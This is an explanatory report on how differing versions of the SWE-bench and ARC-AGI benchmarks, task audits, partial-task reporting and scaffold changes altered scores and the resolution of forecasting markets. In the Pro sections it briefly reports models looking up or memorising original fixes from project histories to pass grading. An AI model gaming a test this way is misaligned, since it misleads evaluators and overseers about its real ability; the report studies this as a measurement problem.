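SWE-bench Verified is a curated subset of 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software repairs. MATH-500 is also a 500-problem subset of a larger test, but a random one. In August 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 16% of the full SWE-bench and 33.2% of Verified. Over the next year, people increasingly said "SWE-bench" when they meant Verified, which left several forecasting questions with two possible answers.

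### How a task is built and graded

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds its tasks from the public history of 12 popular Python projects. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues, and developers submit fixes as pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to the code.

The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests (small programs that check whether the code works). They ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept only the tasks where at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

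An AI system receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the code as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to write a patch, which is an edit to the code. A grading program applies the patch and runs tests that the system hasn't seen. Some check that the patch fixes the problem, and others (a median of 51 per task) check that it hasn't broken anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

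The tests were written for one developer's fix, so they can reject a different fix that also works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that the library ignores a setting called "copy". To pass, a patch must make the library display a warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion that the AI system can't see, which makes the task nearly impossible.

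### Lite and Devin's random quarter

Running all 2,294 tasks is slow and expensive, so in March 2024 the maintainers released SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that are more self-contained and focus on bug fixes. Lite is easier than the full set. Jimenez and colleagues report that Claude 2 scored about 2% on the full set and 3% on Lite, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.3% and 2.7%. By 5 August 2024, the top scores on the official leaderboard were 20% for the full set and 43% for Lite.

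The start-up Cognition saved time differently when it tested Devin, its AI software engineer. It ran Devin on 570 tasks, a randomly chosen 25% of the test, according to its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). Devin solved 79 of them, or 13.86%.

Manifold had two markets on how high SWE-bench scores would go by 2028, one for systems told which files to edit and one for systems that aren't. In the first, *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench WITH assistance, by 2028?*, one user called Devin's score misleading because Cognition had used "a small subset" that contained only pull requests. Other traders pointed out that every SWE-bench task comes from a pull request, and that the benchmark's creators had tested GPT-4 on a random 25% of the tasks. The user conceded that they might be right and admitted not having checked in depth.

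The same user seems to have been responsible for resolving the companion market, Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?*. Someone promised in a comment there to pay out on the 4% and 8% thresholds after a few days, "just to make sure its all legit". The payout came months later, after a trader asked for it.

The traders who defended Devin's score were right. For a random sample of 570 from 2,294, the formula used for MATH-500 gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. Devin's score on the full set would therefore probably have been between 11.4% and 16.3%, well above the 8% threshold. The sampling could have changed the answer only for the next threshold, 16%, and a Yes there was unlikely.

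### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

Cognition had also noticed that the tests for one task required an error message whose exact wording the issue never mentioned, so no system could be expected to get a perfect score without seeing the tests. OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove such tasks, and released the resulting subset as SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024.

According to OpenAI, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much the issue left unclear and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove the task.

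The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both problems, and a few had others. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 539. From these, OpenAI kept as many tasks as it could that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

A task can be missing from Verified without being faulty. Of the 1,794 missing tasks, about 1,160 failed the screening, about 40 passed but weren't needed, and 595 were never screened.

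The 16% and 33.2% scores both come from GPT-4o running with Agentless, a scaffold (the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools). An older system, SWE-agent with GPT-4, shows a similar jump. The SWE-bench website lists its score on the full set as 12.47%, and *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) reports 22.4% on Verified.

Part of the increase could come from an easier mix of tasks. OpenAI's developers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take more than an hour, compared with 9% of those in Verified. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that removing faulty tasks caused much of the increase.

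The screening also removed some solvable tasks. GPT-4o scored 16% on the full set, so if all the flagged tasks had been impossible, it would have scored about 50% on the rest (16 divided by 0.317). It scored 33.2%, which implies that it solved roughly 8% of the flagged tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that its filter was probably overzealous.

OpenAI announced that Verified "supersedes" both the original test and Lite, but the maintainers didn't withdraw either one and still list all three on their website.

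### The 2024 market on a 50% score

Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench* was a small market, with 16 traders, on whether this would happen in 2024 ("SWE" stands for software engineering). The title didn't specify a set of tasks. After SWE-bench Verified came out, the market's creator asked traders how they felt about making the market explicitly about Verified, and explained that a score of 100% was possible on Verified but not on the full set.

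The creator also proposed a vote, with the market staying on the full set if a majority of traders opposed the change, and added that "to make it fairer, it should be a majority of people voting NO". This could mean a majority of all traders voting against the change, or a majority of those who had bet on No, since they stood to lose from a switch to an easier test. No vote appears in the comments. The market resolved No on 1 January 2025.

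By then, systems had been above 50% on Verified for about two months. When Anthropic wrote about its updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, no model had passed 50%. Claude scored 49%, or 245 of the 500 tasks, six fewer than the market's wording would have required. At the start of November, Neubig and Wang (2024) announced in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* that their system had scored 53% using the same model.

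*OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) found that OpenHands and Anthropic's system were nearly identical, with almost the same instructions and the same editing tool. Even so, OpenHands solved 60 tasks that Anthropic's system missed, and Anthropic's solved 40 that OpenHands missed. Some of this difference is probably chance. One of the OpenHands developers replied that running the same code on the same problems typically gives different results each time.

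When *UTBoost* (2025) re-graded leaderboard entries with additional tests, the OpenHands score fell from 53.0% to 51.8%, which is too small a drop to matter here.

The best Verified score at the end of 2024 depends on what counts as a score:

- **55.0%** was the figure for Amazon's Q Developer Agent, which led the official leaderboard on 28 December.
- **62.2%** was the year's best according to a trader's comment on a later market, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*. The description of another market, Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, gives the same figure. The entry was probably dated December but posted after the 28th.
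- **71.7%** was OpenAI's own figure for o3, a model that it had announced but not released.

All three are above 50%. The top score on the full set was much lower, at 20% on 5 August and probably around 30% by the end of the year. The 30% estimate is based on SWE-agent and Agentless, the two systems with scores on both sets, which scored about half as high on the full set as on Verified. By the same rough method, even o3 would have scored no more than about 40% on the full set.

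| Set | Tasks | How chosen | Top score in 2024 | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SWE-bench | 2,294 | Automatic filters | 20% in August, probably about 30% by December | No |
| Lite | 300 | Self-contained bug fixes | At least 43% | Not on the scores above |
| Verified | 500 | Screened by developers | 55.0%, 62.2% or 71.7% | Yes |

The outcome therefore depended on which version was used. No was the correct resolution for the full set, the only version that fit the market's original wording well. But the creator had proposed switching to Verified unless a majority objected. If nobody voted, a trader who took the proposal literally could have expected the market to switch and resolve Yes.

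A 50% threshold was also a much harder target on the full set than it appeared. If the 1,699 tasks OpenAI screened were typical, about 68% of the full set would have failed the screening. A system that solved every sound task would still have had to solve more than a quarter of the rest to pass 50%, and GPT-4o had solved about 8% of those.

Other markets had similar gaps. Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench assistance, by 2025?* was due to resolve on "the SWE-bench leaderboard standings" at the end of 2024, but it didn't specify which leaderboard. At one point traders put the chance of reaching its 40% threshold at 46%. By August, the top score on Lite had passed 40%, while the top score on the full set was half that. The market also covered only systems that are told which files to edit, which excluded agents such as Devin.

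Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate* described the full 2,294-task set. However, it required OpenAI to publish the score, and by the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the company was reporting results on Verified instead. A resolver would have had to either accept a Verified score or wait for a full-set score that might never appear.

### The Metaculus question with an edited title

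Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) opened on 16 August 2024, three days after Verified came out. Its title now ends with "[Edit: Verified version]". The nine forecasters' median was 29 July 2025, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from February 2025 to September 2026.

The edit probably changed the answer by years. The best score on Verified was just under 75% in the summer of 2025 and 80.9% by the end of the year, so a system passed the threshold within a few months of the median forecast. To reach the threshold on the full set, a system that solved every sound task would also have had to solve about 63% of the flagged ones. That might never happen, and the question was due to stay open until the end of 2060.

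The page gives no date for the edit. It did little harm if it was made within hours of the question opening, but any predictions forecasters had already submitted for the full set became answers to an easier question. The 90% and 97.5% questions that followed on Metaculus in September 2024 had "(Verified Version)" in their titles from the start.

By early 2025, "SWE-bench" could mean SWE-bench Verified even on a forecasting site. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) has "Verified" in its title, but the benchmark appears in the page's address as just "swe-bench".

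### Forecasts for the end of 2025

That question was one of several copied from an item in the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, which the website AI Digest ran with 421 participants. The item asked for the best score on Verified by 31 December 2025. Epoch AI reports a median forecast of 88% and an outcome of 80.9%, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

The survey named the right version, but the current best score it listed changed while people were answering. The score was first given as 55.0%, from Amazon's agent, and several weeks later AI Digest updated it to 71.7% to reflect o3. Some participants had evidently reasoned from the lower figure, but the median forecast was still too high.

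The ten forecasters on Metaculus overshot further in February 2025. Their median was 94.2%, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 90.5% to 96.9%. The last estimate shown on another copy of the question, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, was much lower, at 81.8%. The scenario *AI 2027* was also too optimistic, predicting 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the best actual score at 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1.

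Forecasts this high depend on how many faulty tasks remain in Verified. One Manifold trader argued that the best score would probably end up above 90% if about 3% of the tasks were faulty and below 90% if about 7% were. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five top systems could solve, and judged 14 of those 40 to be invalid. They estimated that between 5% and 10% of all the tasks were faulty, which would put the highest fair score between 90% and 95%. The Metaculus median was close to the top of that range.

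Epoch AI found that the models it had run had, between them, solved 87% of the tasks, so faulty tasks don't explain why the 2025 result was as low as 80.9%. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had the top score, 93.9%, according to *Codex CLI SWE-Bench Scores and Benchmark Results Explained* (2026). Some of that gain may reflect memorised answers, one of the problems behind OpenAI's 2026 audit of Verified and its move to a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

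### OpenAI's 477 tasks

Scores reported for "SWE-bench Verified" didn't always cover all 500 tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9%. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explains that this score omits 23 tasks that didn't run reliably on OpenAI's computers, and lists them. *Introducing GPT-5* describes the remaining 477 as "a fixed subset".

Suppose a developer leaves out *k* of *N* tasks and scores *s* on the rest. The lowest possible score on all *N* tasks assumes that the system would have failed every omitted task, and the highest assumes that it would have solved them all:

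lowest = *s*(*N* − *k*)/*N*

highest = lowest + *k*/*N*

GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 tasks is equivalent to solving about 357.3 of them. No whole number of solved tasks gives 74.9%, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs. On all 500 tasks, GPT-5 would score between 71.5%, if it failed all 23 omitted tasks, and 76.1%, if it solved them all.

This range includes 75%, which was a boundary in Manifold's version of the survey question. One option covered scores from 70% to 75% and the next covered 75% to 85%, with a score of exactly 75% counting towards the higher one. If GPT-5's result had been the best of the year, the published 74.9% would have put it in the lower option. To reach 75% on the full 500 tasks, the model would have needed to solve 18 of the 23 omitted ones (78%). That is only slightly better than its score on the other 477, so the published figure isn't enough to tell which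 option its score on all 500 would have fallen in.

A month later, OpenAI announced in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) that it had fixed the technical problem and would now report on all 500 tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5's score in that release as 72.8%, or 364 tasks. If the model's results on the original 477 tasks were unchanged, it solved only about 7 of the 23 that OpenAI had left out. Some of the drop could be ordinary variation between runs.

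The 23 weren't a random sample of Verified. Seven come from matplotlib, a charting library, and only two from Django, a web framework that supplies nearly half of the benchmark. The sampling formula used for Devin therefore doesn't apply, and a resolver has to use the wider range between the lowest and highest possible scores.

The description of the Manifold market *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* required "the standard SWE-Bench Verified methodology" but didn't specify whether a run on fewer than the full 500 tasks would qualify. A trader complained that OpenAI was reporting on only 477. This didn't affect how the market resolved, because the 80.9% outcome was well inside the 75% to 85% option.

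The omitted tasks could have mattered more for a market about which company was ahead. Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* was to resolve using the scores in companies' own press releases. In August 2025, OpenAI's 74.9% for GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Anthropic's 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks was 72.8%, which put Anthropic ahead.

The gap was also small at the end of the year, when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%. If OpenAI had still been leaving out the 23 tasks, and this had raised GPT-5.2's score by 2.1 points, as it did GPT-5's, OpenAI would have appeared to be ahead. Unlike the corrections to FrontierMath, which applied to every system, OpenAI's omissions changed only its own scores.

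### Epoch AI's 484 tasks and new scaffold

Other testers have left out tasks too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484 of the 500 tasks, omitting 16 that don't run reliably on Epoch's computers. It notes that Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later releases. With 16 tasks left out, a model's score on the full 500 could fall anywhere in a range 3.2 points wide.

Epoch AI expects the real effect to be much smaller, because at least one model had solved 11 of the 16 in runs by SWE-bench's maintainers. It also recalculated GPT-5 mini's score from one of those runs, which was 59.9% on all 500 tasks and 59.8% without the 16. This comparison is cleaner than GPT-5's drop from 74.9% to 72.8% because both scores come from the same run and differ only in which tasks are counted.

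The scaffold can affect a score far more than a few missing tasks. In June 2025, Brand and Denain reported that a version of the model DeepSeek R1 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools. Its developer had reported 57.6% with Agentless, almost 25 points higher on nominally the same benchmark.

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI replaced its scaffold, updated the software environments the tasks run in, and changed the limits on how much text a model can process. It then retested key models, and their scores rose significantly. The main chart now shows only results from the new setup. SWE-bench's maintainers also changed the simple scaffold they use to compare models, and they warn that results from its first and second releases aren't necessarily comparable.

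Epoch AI labelled its new setup version 2.0.0 but kept the name "SWE-bench Verified". A question that used its chart could therefore have resolved No on 11 February and Yes a few days later, even if no company had released a new model in between.

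## SWE-bench Pro: a recommended successor that was disowned within the year

On 23 February 2026, eighteen months after releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on that benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation without naming another test. Scale AI published a repaired version of Pro in October, and the best system solved 99.4% of its tasks.

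### The February audit of Verified

By early 2026 the top scores on Verified had stalled at around 80%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 (59.4%) to be so flawed that even the best programmer or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

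In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests rejected working solutions that differed from the original developer's in some detail. One of these tasks is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The original fix added a function called "get_annotation", and the tests require that name. The task description doesn't mention it, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another 26 tasks had tests for features that the description left out, and 7 had other problems.

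The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. If the other 362 tasks are sound, 16.4% of Verified's tasks are faulty, which is still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated.

OpenAI also found that models had memorised some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or fixes. In one case Gemini recalled the fix, down to the line numbers, from the task's ID alone. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks this worked for, so the test doesn't show how much memorisation raised any model's score.

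GPT-5.2's results give a rough idea of how much memorisation can raise a score. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. If those 31 tasks had counted as failures, the model's published score of 80.0% would have been 73.8%. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, and the model may also have memorised answers to sound tasks, so the 6-point difference is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of memorisation.

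### Why OpenAI chose Pro, and what it found in July

Scale AI built Pro from 1,865 tasks in 41 software projects and made 731 of the tasks public. The public tasks come from projects whose licences require derived code to stay open, which Scale AI hoped would discourage AI developers from training on them. It also added missing details to vague task descriptions instead of discarding the tasks.

In an interview for Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins said OpenAI chose Pro because its tasks were bigger and more varied than Verified's, and there was much less sign that models had memorised them. When OpenAI probed models about Pro in the same way, none could reproduce a complete fix.

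Other organisations also moved to Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track the new test on its public dashboard.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the post in which OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. CodingFleet, a site that tracks coding scores, attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) dates OpenAI's post to July.

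This second audit began with an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. That review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's "about 30%" lies between the two figures.

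The faults were similar to those in Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from OpenLibrary, a library catalogue, where the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two. OpenAI also counted tests so weak that an incomplete solution can pass, a fault it hadn't reported for Verified.

### Why models scored above the ceiling

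A system can pass tasks that were counted as faulty. If none could, the highest possible score on Verified would be 83.6% (418 of 500 tasks), and the highest on Pro would be 72.6% using the lower count of broken tasks or 65.9% using the higher one. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 80.3% on Pro by passing 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks in the lower count, or 105 of the 249 in the higher one.

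Scores on Verified have also exceeded its supposed ceiling. In results dated 1 September 2026, Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, or 485 of 500 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had found faulty.

| | Verified | Pro, lower count | Pro, higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Judged faulty | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Ceiling if nobody can pass a faulty task | 83.6% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
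| Score used for comparison | 97.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Fewest faulty tasks behind that score | 67 | 56 | 105 |
| Faulty tasks needed for 90% | 32 | 127 | 176 |
| Faulty tasks needed for 95% | 57 | 164 | 213 |

The last two rows assume that the system solves every sound task.

Weak tests make a task easier to pass, which explains part of the excess on Pro. They were the main fault in about 30 tasks on the lower count and 69 on the higher one. Leaving those tasks out of the counts raises the ceiling to 75–77%, still below 80.3%.

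A model can also guess what a hidden test requires. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 Pro tasks whose faulty instructions Scale AI had since repaired. On the original version, 9 of these tasks had each been passed by at least one system, while no system tested had passed any of the other 18.

Models also sometimes look up the answer, since the original fixes are public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on Pro in tests by the coding-tool company Cursor. After Cursor removed the projects' later history and restricted internet access, the score fell to 73.0%. This is close to the 72.6% ceiling, but probably by coincidence, since the model likely failed some sound tasks and passed some faulty ones.

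The Decoder reports that Anthropic's own figure for Opus 4.8 on Pro was lower still, at 69.2%. The model's score varied by almost 18 points depending on who tested it.

"Broken" in these audits therefore means that a task's grade is unreliable. A forecaster who read the February audit and treated 84% as a hard limit would have thought a score of 90% on Verified almost impossible in 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% within two months. A score of 95% would have seemed even less likely, since it requires passing at least 57 of the 82 faulty tasks, but by September Vals AI had seven models at 95% or above. Even the SWE-bench authors set the ceiling too low, if Latent Space is right that they put it between 87% and 95%.

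The faults change what a high threshold measures. A system can reach a threshold of up to about 84% on Verified by solving only sound tasks. Above that, it also has to pass tasks whose tests require something the instructions don't mention, and memorising the original fix helps with those. Two systems that are equally good at programming could fall on opposite sides of a 95% threshold because one had seen more of Django's release notes.

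Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* asked about this threshold on Verified. In May 2026 its traders gave 2026 an 82% chance, so they evidently didn't believe in a ceiling of 84%. The market accepts results from the official SWE-bench leaderboard or "another credible source", so Vals AI's figures should be enough for it to resolve as 2026.

### How Scale AI and others responded

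Scale AI accepted that Pro had serious problems and repaired it. Dan and colleagues, most of whom work there, describe a new version with 642 tasks, made by changing 391 of the original 731 and removing 89. The revision therefore changed or removed 66% of the tasks, more than twice the share that OpenAI estimated were broken. The two figures count different things. In 228 of the 391 repaired tasks, the main problem was in the grading program or the software environment, and most of these repairs did not change the instructions.

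Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. A rewritten instruction was accepted only if another engineer, who hadn't seen the original task, used the new text alone to write a solution that passed the hidden tests. Scale AI also cut off internet access during the test, except to the model, and graded each solution on a fresh copy of the software.

Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks, and at least one other leading system solved each of those four. A score of 100% is therefore possible on the new version, but there is almost no room left to measure progress by the best models. Dan and colleagues suggest using it for cheaper models, and they offer a "Hard" subset of 51 tasks on which scores run from 52.9% to 98.0%. They also acknowledge that cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model memorised in training.

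Another team had produced its own repaired set, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which revises 102 tasks. By the autumn, "SWE-bench Pro" could mean the original or either of two corrected versions, and the name SWE-Bench Pro Verified was easily confused with SWE-bench Verified.

Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June because some models were copying fixes from the projects' histories. It switched to DeepSWE, a test from Datacurve. The Decoder reports that the change raised OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, from 65 points to 76, so that it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The corrections to FrontierMath, by contrast, had left the rankings broadly similar.

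The SWE-bench team kept Verified's leaderboard online, and not every developer stopped using the benchmark when OpenAI did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, still has a section on both Verified and Pro. Vals AI has since stopped running Verified on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

Reporting of Pro scores has become patchy. According to Morph, a company that sells coding tools, several prominent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, had no Pro score on either of two main leaderboards in mid-September. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.9% on a leaderboard that collects developers' own figures. The best score on Scale AI's leaderboard was 61.5%, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

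### The market on Claude Sonnet 5

Manifold's small market *Will Claude Sonnet 5 exceed 85% on SWE-bench verified?* was already open when OpenAI abandoned the test. A trader posted a link to the announcement and asked what would happen if nobody reported a Verified score for the model, or if the maintainers updated or renamed the test in a way that changed the scoring. The creator replied that the market was about SWE-bench Verified, so a score of 85% on a renamed test would resolve it No.

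Manifold added an AI-written summary of this reply to the market's description on 23 February, the day of OpenAI's announcement. The summary extends the ruling to a version that has been "significantly updated" and says that the market concerns the benchmark as it existed when the market opened. The creator had mentioned only a change of name, and hadn't said what would happen if no score appeared.

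Under this ruling, the market could resolve No because of a name change, however good the model was. In mid-March, one trader, apparently a bot, put the risk of losing this way at 10% to 15% but bought Yes anyway. More than three months before Anthropic released Sonnet 5, the trader also said the model had already scored 82.1%. By May the market's probability of Yes was 61%.

Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on 30 June. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5* (Polinder, 2026) gives the model's Verified score as 85.2%. That is 426 of the 500 tasks, one more than the 425 that would make exactly 85%. Vals AI tested the same model with a much simpler scaffold and got 79.6%.

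| Test | Source of the score | Claude Sonnet 5 | Above 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Reported at release | 85.2% | Yes |
| Verified | Vals AI | 79.6% | No |
| Pro, original | Anthropic | 63.2% | No |
| Pro, repaired by Scale AI | Dan and colleagues | 93.2% | Yes |

The creator's ruling excludes the two Pro scores. Verified kept its name and its 500 tasks, so the ruling shouldn't require the market to resolve No. That leaves the two Verified scores, and the market's description doesn't specify whose score counts. The release figure is the natural choice because traders usually mean the number a company announces, and using it would favour Yes by a margin of one task.

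Sonnet 5 scored 30 points higher on the repaired version of Pro than on the original. Most of that gain can't come from dropping bad tasks. Sonnet 5 solved 462 tasks on the original, or 63.2%, and even if it had failed all 89 discarded tasks, removing them would have raised its score to only 72.0%. The other 21 points or more must come from the repairs, the new grading program and differences in how the testers ran the model.

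### Following "the recommended successor"

Suppose someone had asked in January 2026 whether any system would score 90% on Verified by the end of the year. The question has a successor clause that applies the threshold to the replacement if OpenAI recommends one.

In March the clause would have seemed to work well. OpenAI had named a single test, which was public and had plenty of room for improvement. The resolver would have moved the question to Pro, so Mythos Preview's 93.9% on Verified in April wouldn't have counted. The best developer-reported score on Pro in mid-September was 89.9%, which corresponds to 657 of the 731 tasks, one fewer than a score of 90% requires.

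By December the clause has no clear meaning. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation and hasn't made another. A resolver applying the clause for the first time would find no recommended successor, go back to Verified and declare Yes. One who had already moved the question to Pro in March could reasonably leave it there, and would declare No unless a newer model had passed 90%. If the resolver treated Scale AI's repaired version as the current form of Pro, the answer would be Yes, since nine of the eleven systems that Dan and colleagues tested scored above 90%.

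If the clause had named Artificial Analysis as the authority instead of OpenAI, the question would have moved to DeepSWE in June. It would have stayed on Verified if the clause had depended on the SWE-bench team, which never retired that benchmark.

Naming Pro from the start doesn't avoid the problem. Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027?* resolves according to the highest score on Scale AI's leaderboard for the public tasks. In May traders gave a 44% chance to a score between 90% and 100%, and a 3% chance to one between 60% and 69%. They were probably thinking of the scores that developers announce. If the top score on Scale AI's leaderboard is still 61.5% on 1 January, the market will resolve to the 60% to 69% range.

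Early in the year, one trader bet against a large rise, reasoning that GPT-5.4 had improved on GPT-5.2 by only about 2 points. Developers' own scores soon made that argument look wrong, but it held up much better on the leaderboard that decides the market. The bet could still fail if Scale AI adds results for its repaired version to the same page before January. The top score there could then jump from 61.5% to 99.4%, and the market's description doesn't specify whether the new version would count.

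## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: the same 85% threshold on a harder test

ARC-AGI is a collection of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. In 2024 the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation began a yearly contest on it, with a Grand Prize for the first eligible system to score 85%. Nobody won it that year. In 2025 the Foundation moved the contest to a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, and left the threshold at 85%. A forecasting question about "85% on ARC" could then refer to either version. It could also refer either to a system reaching the score or to the Foundation paying the prize.

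### The puzzles and the people who checked them

Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling in enclosed shapes. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* allows two attempts at each test grid and gives credit only for an exact match.

Progress on version 1 was slow for years. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on version 2, the winner of a 2020 contest scored 20% with a program-search method, and the best score was still around 34% in early 2024. Version 2 keeps the format but leaves out puzzles that a program can solve by trying huge numbers of simple rules. Many of the new puzzles combine several rules or use a rule that depends on the context.

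The Foundation also tested the new puzzles on more people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on that year's contest, says that only two people had tried version 1's private tasks. They scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task. For version 2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and each task in the final set was solved by at least two people.

The 85% threshold therefore looks like a different standard on each version. It is below both testers' scores on version 1 but well above the average person's 60% on version 2, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Much of this difference probably comes from who took the test. A trader on Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* quoted a paper in which the average person scored about 62% on version 1's public puzzles.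 The two versions may be about equally hard for ordinary people, even though version 2 was harder for AI systems.

### What o3 scored on each version

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a preview of the model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with far more computing power. The model OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at its medium setting.

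o3's two most famous scores, 87.5% on version 1 and 3% on version 2, come from different systems, the preview and the released model. At medium compute, the released model scored 53% on version 1 and 3% on version 2. The change of system therefore accounts for about 34 of the more than 84 points between the famous scores, and the change of test for the other 50. The released model's high-compute scores can't be used for this comparison because at that setting it timed out or failed to respond on most of version 2.

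By 2026 many models had scores on both versions. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 37 such entries from 9 June to 20 November. Thirteen score above 85% on both versions, six score below 85% on both, and the other 18 score above 85% on version 1 but below it on version 2. So for about half of the entries, whether the model has reached "85% on ARC" depends on the version.

The drop from version 1 to version 2 varies a lot between models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and xAI's Grok 4.6 both score 87.5% on version 1, but on version 2 Qwen scores 42.4% and Grok 67.1%, so one score can't be reliably converted into the other. Version 1 also no longer separates the top models. Ten entries score exactly 98.5%, which suggests that they all miss the same one or two puzzles.

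### A Grand Prize on a changing test

The 2024 contest ran from 11 June to 10 November and offered $600,000 to the first team to score 85% on version 1's private puzzles. Teams had to publish their code and run it without internet access on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site. This ruled out models such as o3, which outsiders can use only through OpenAI's servers. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest. MindsAI, which scored 55.5%, didn't publish its code, so the best eligible score was 53.5%.

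On 24 March 2025 the Foundation released version 2 and moved the contest to it. The Grand Prize again required 85%, now on version 2's private puzzles. The winning score was 24.03%, less than half of the previous winner's, so someone who followed only the winning scores would have thought the field had got worse. ARC Prize kept the Grand Prize money for a second year.

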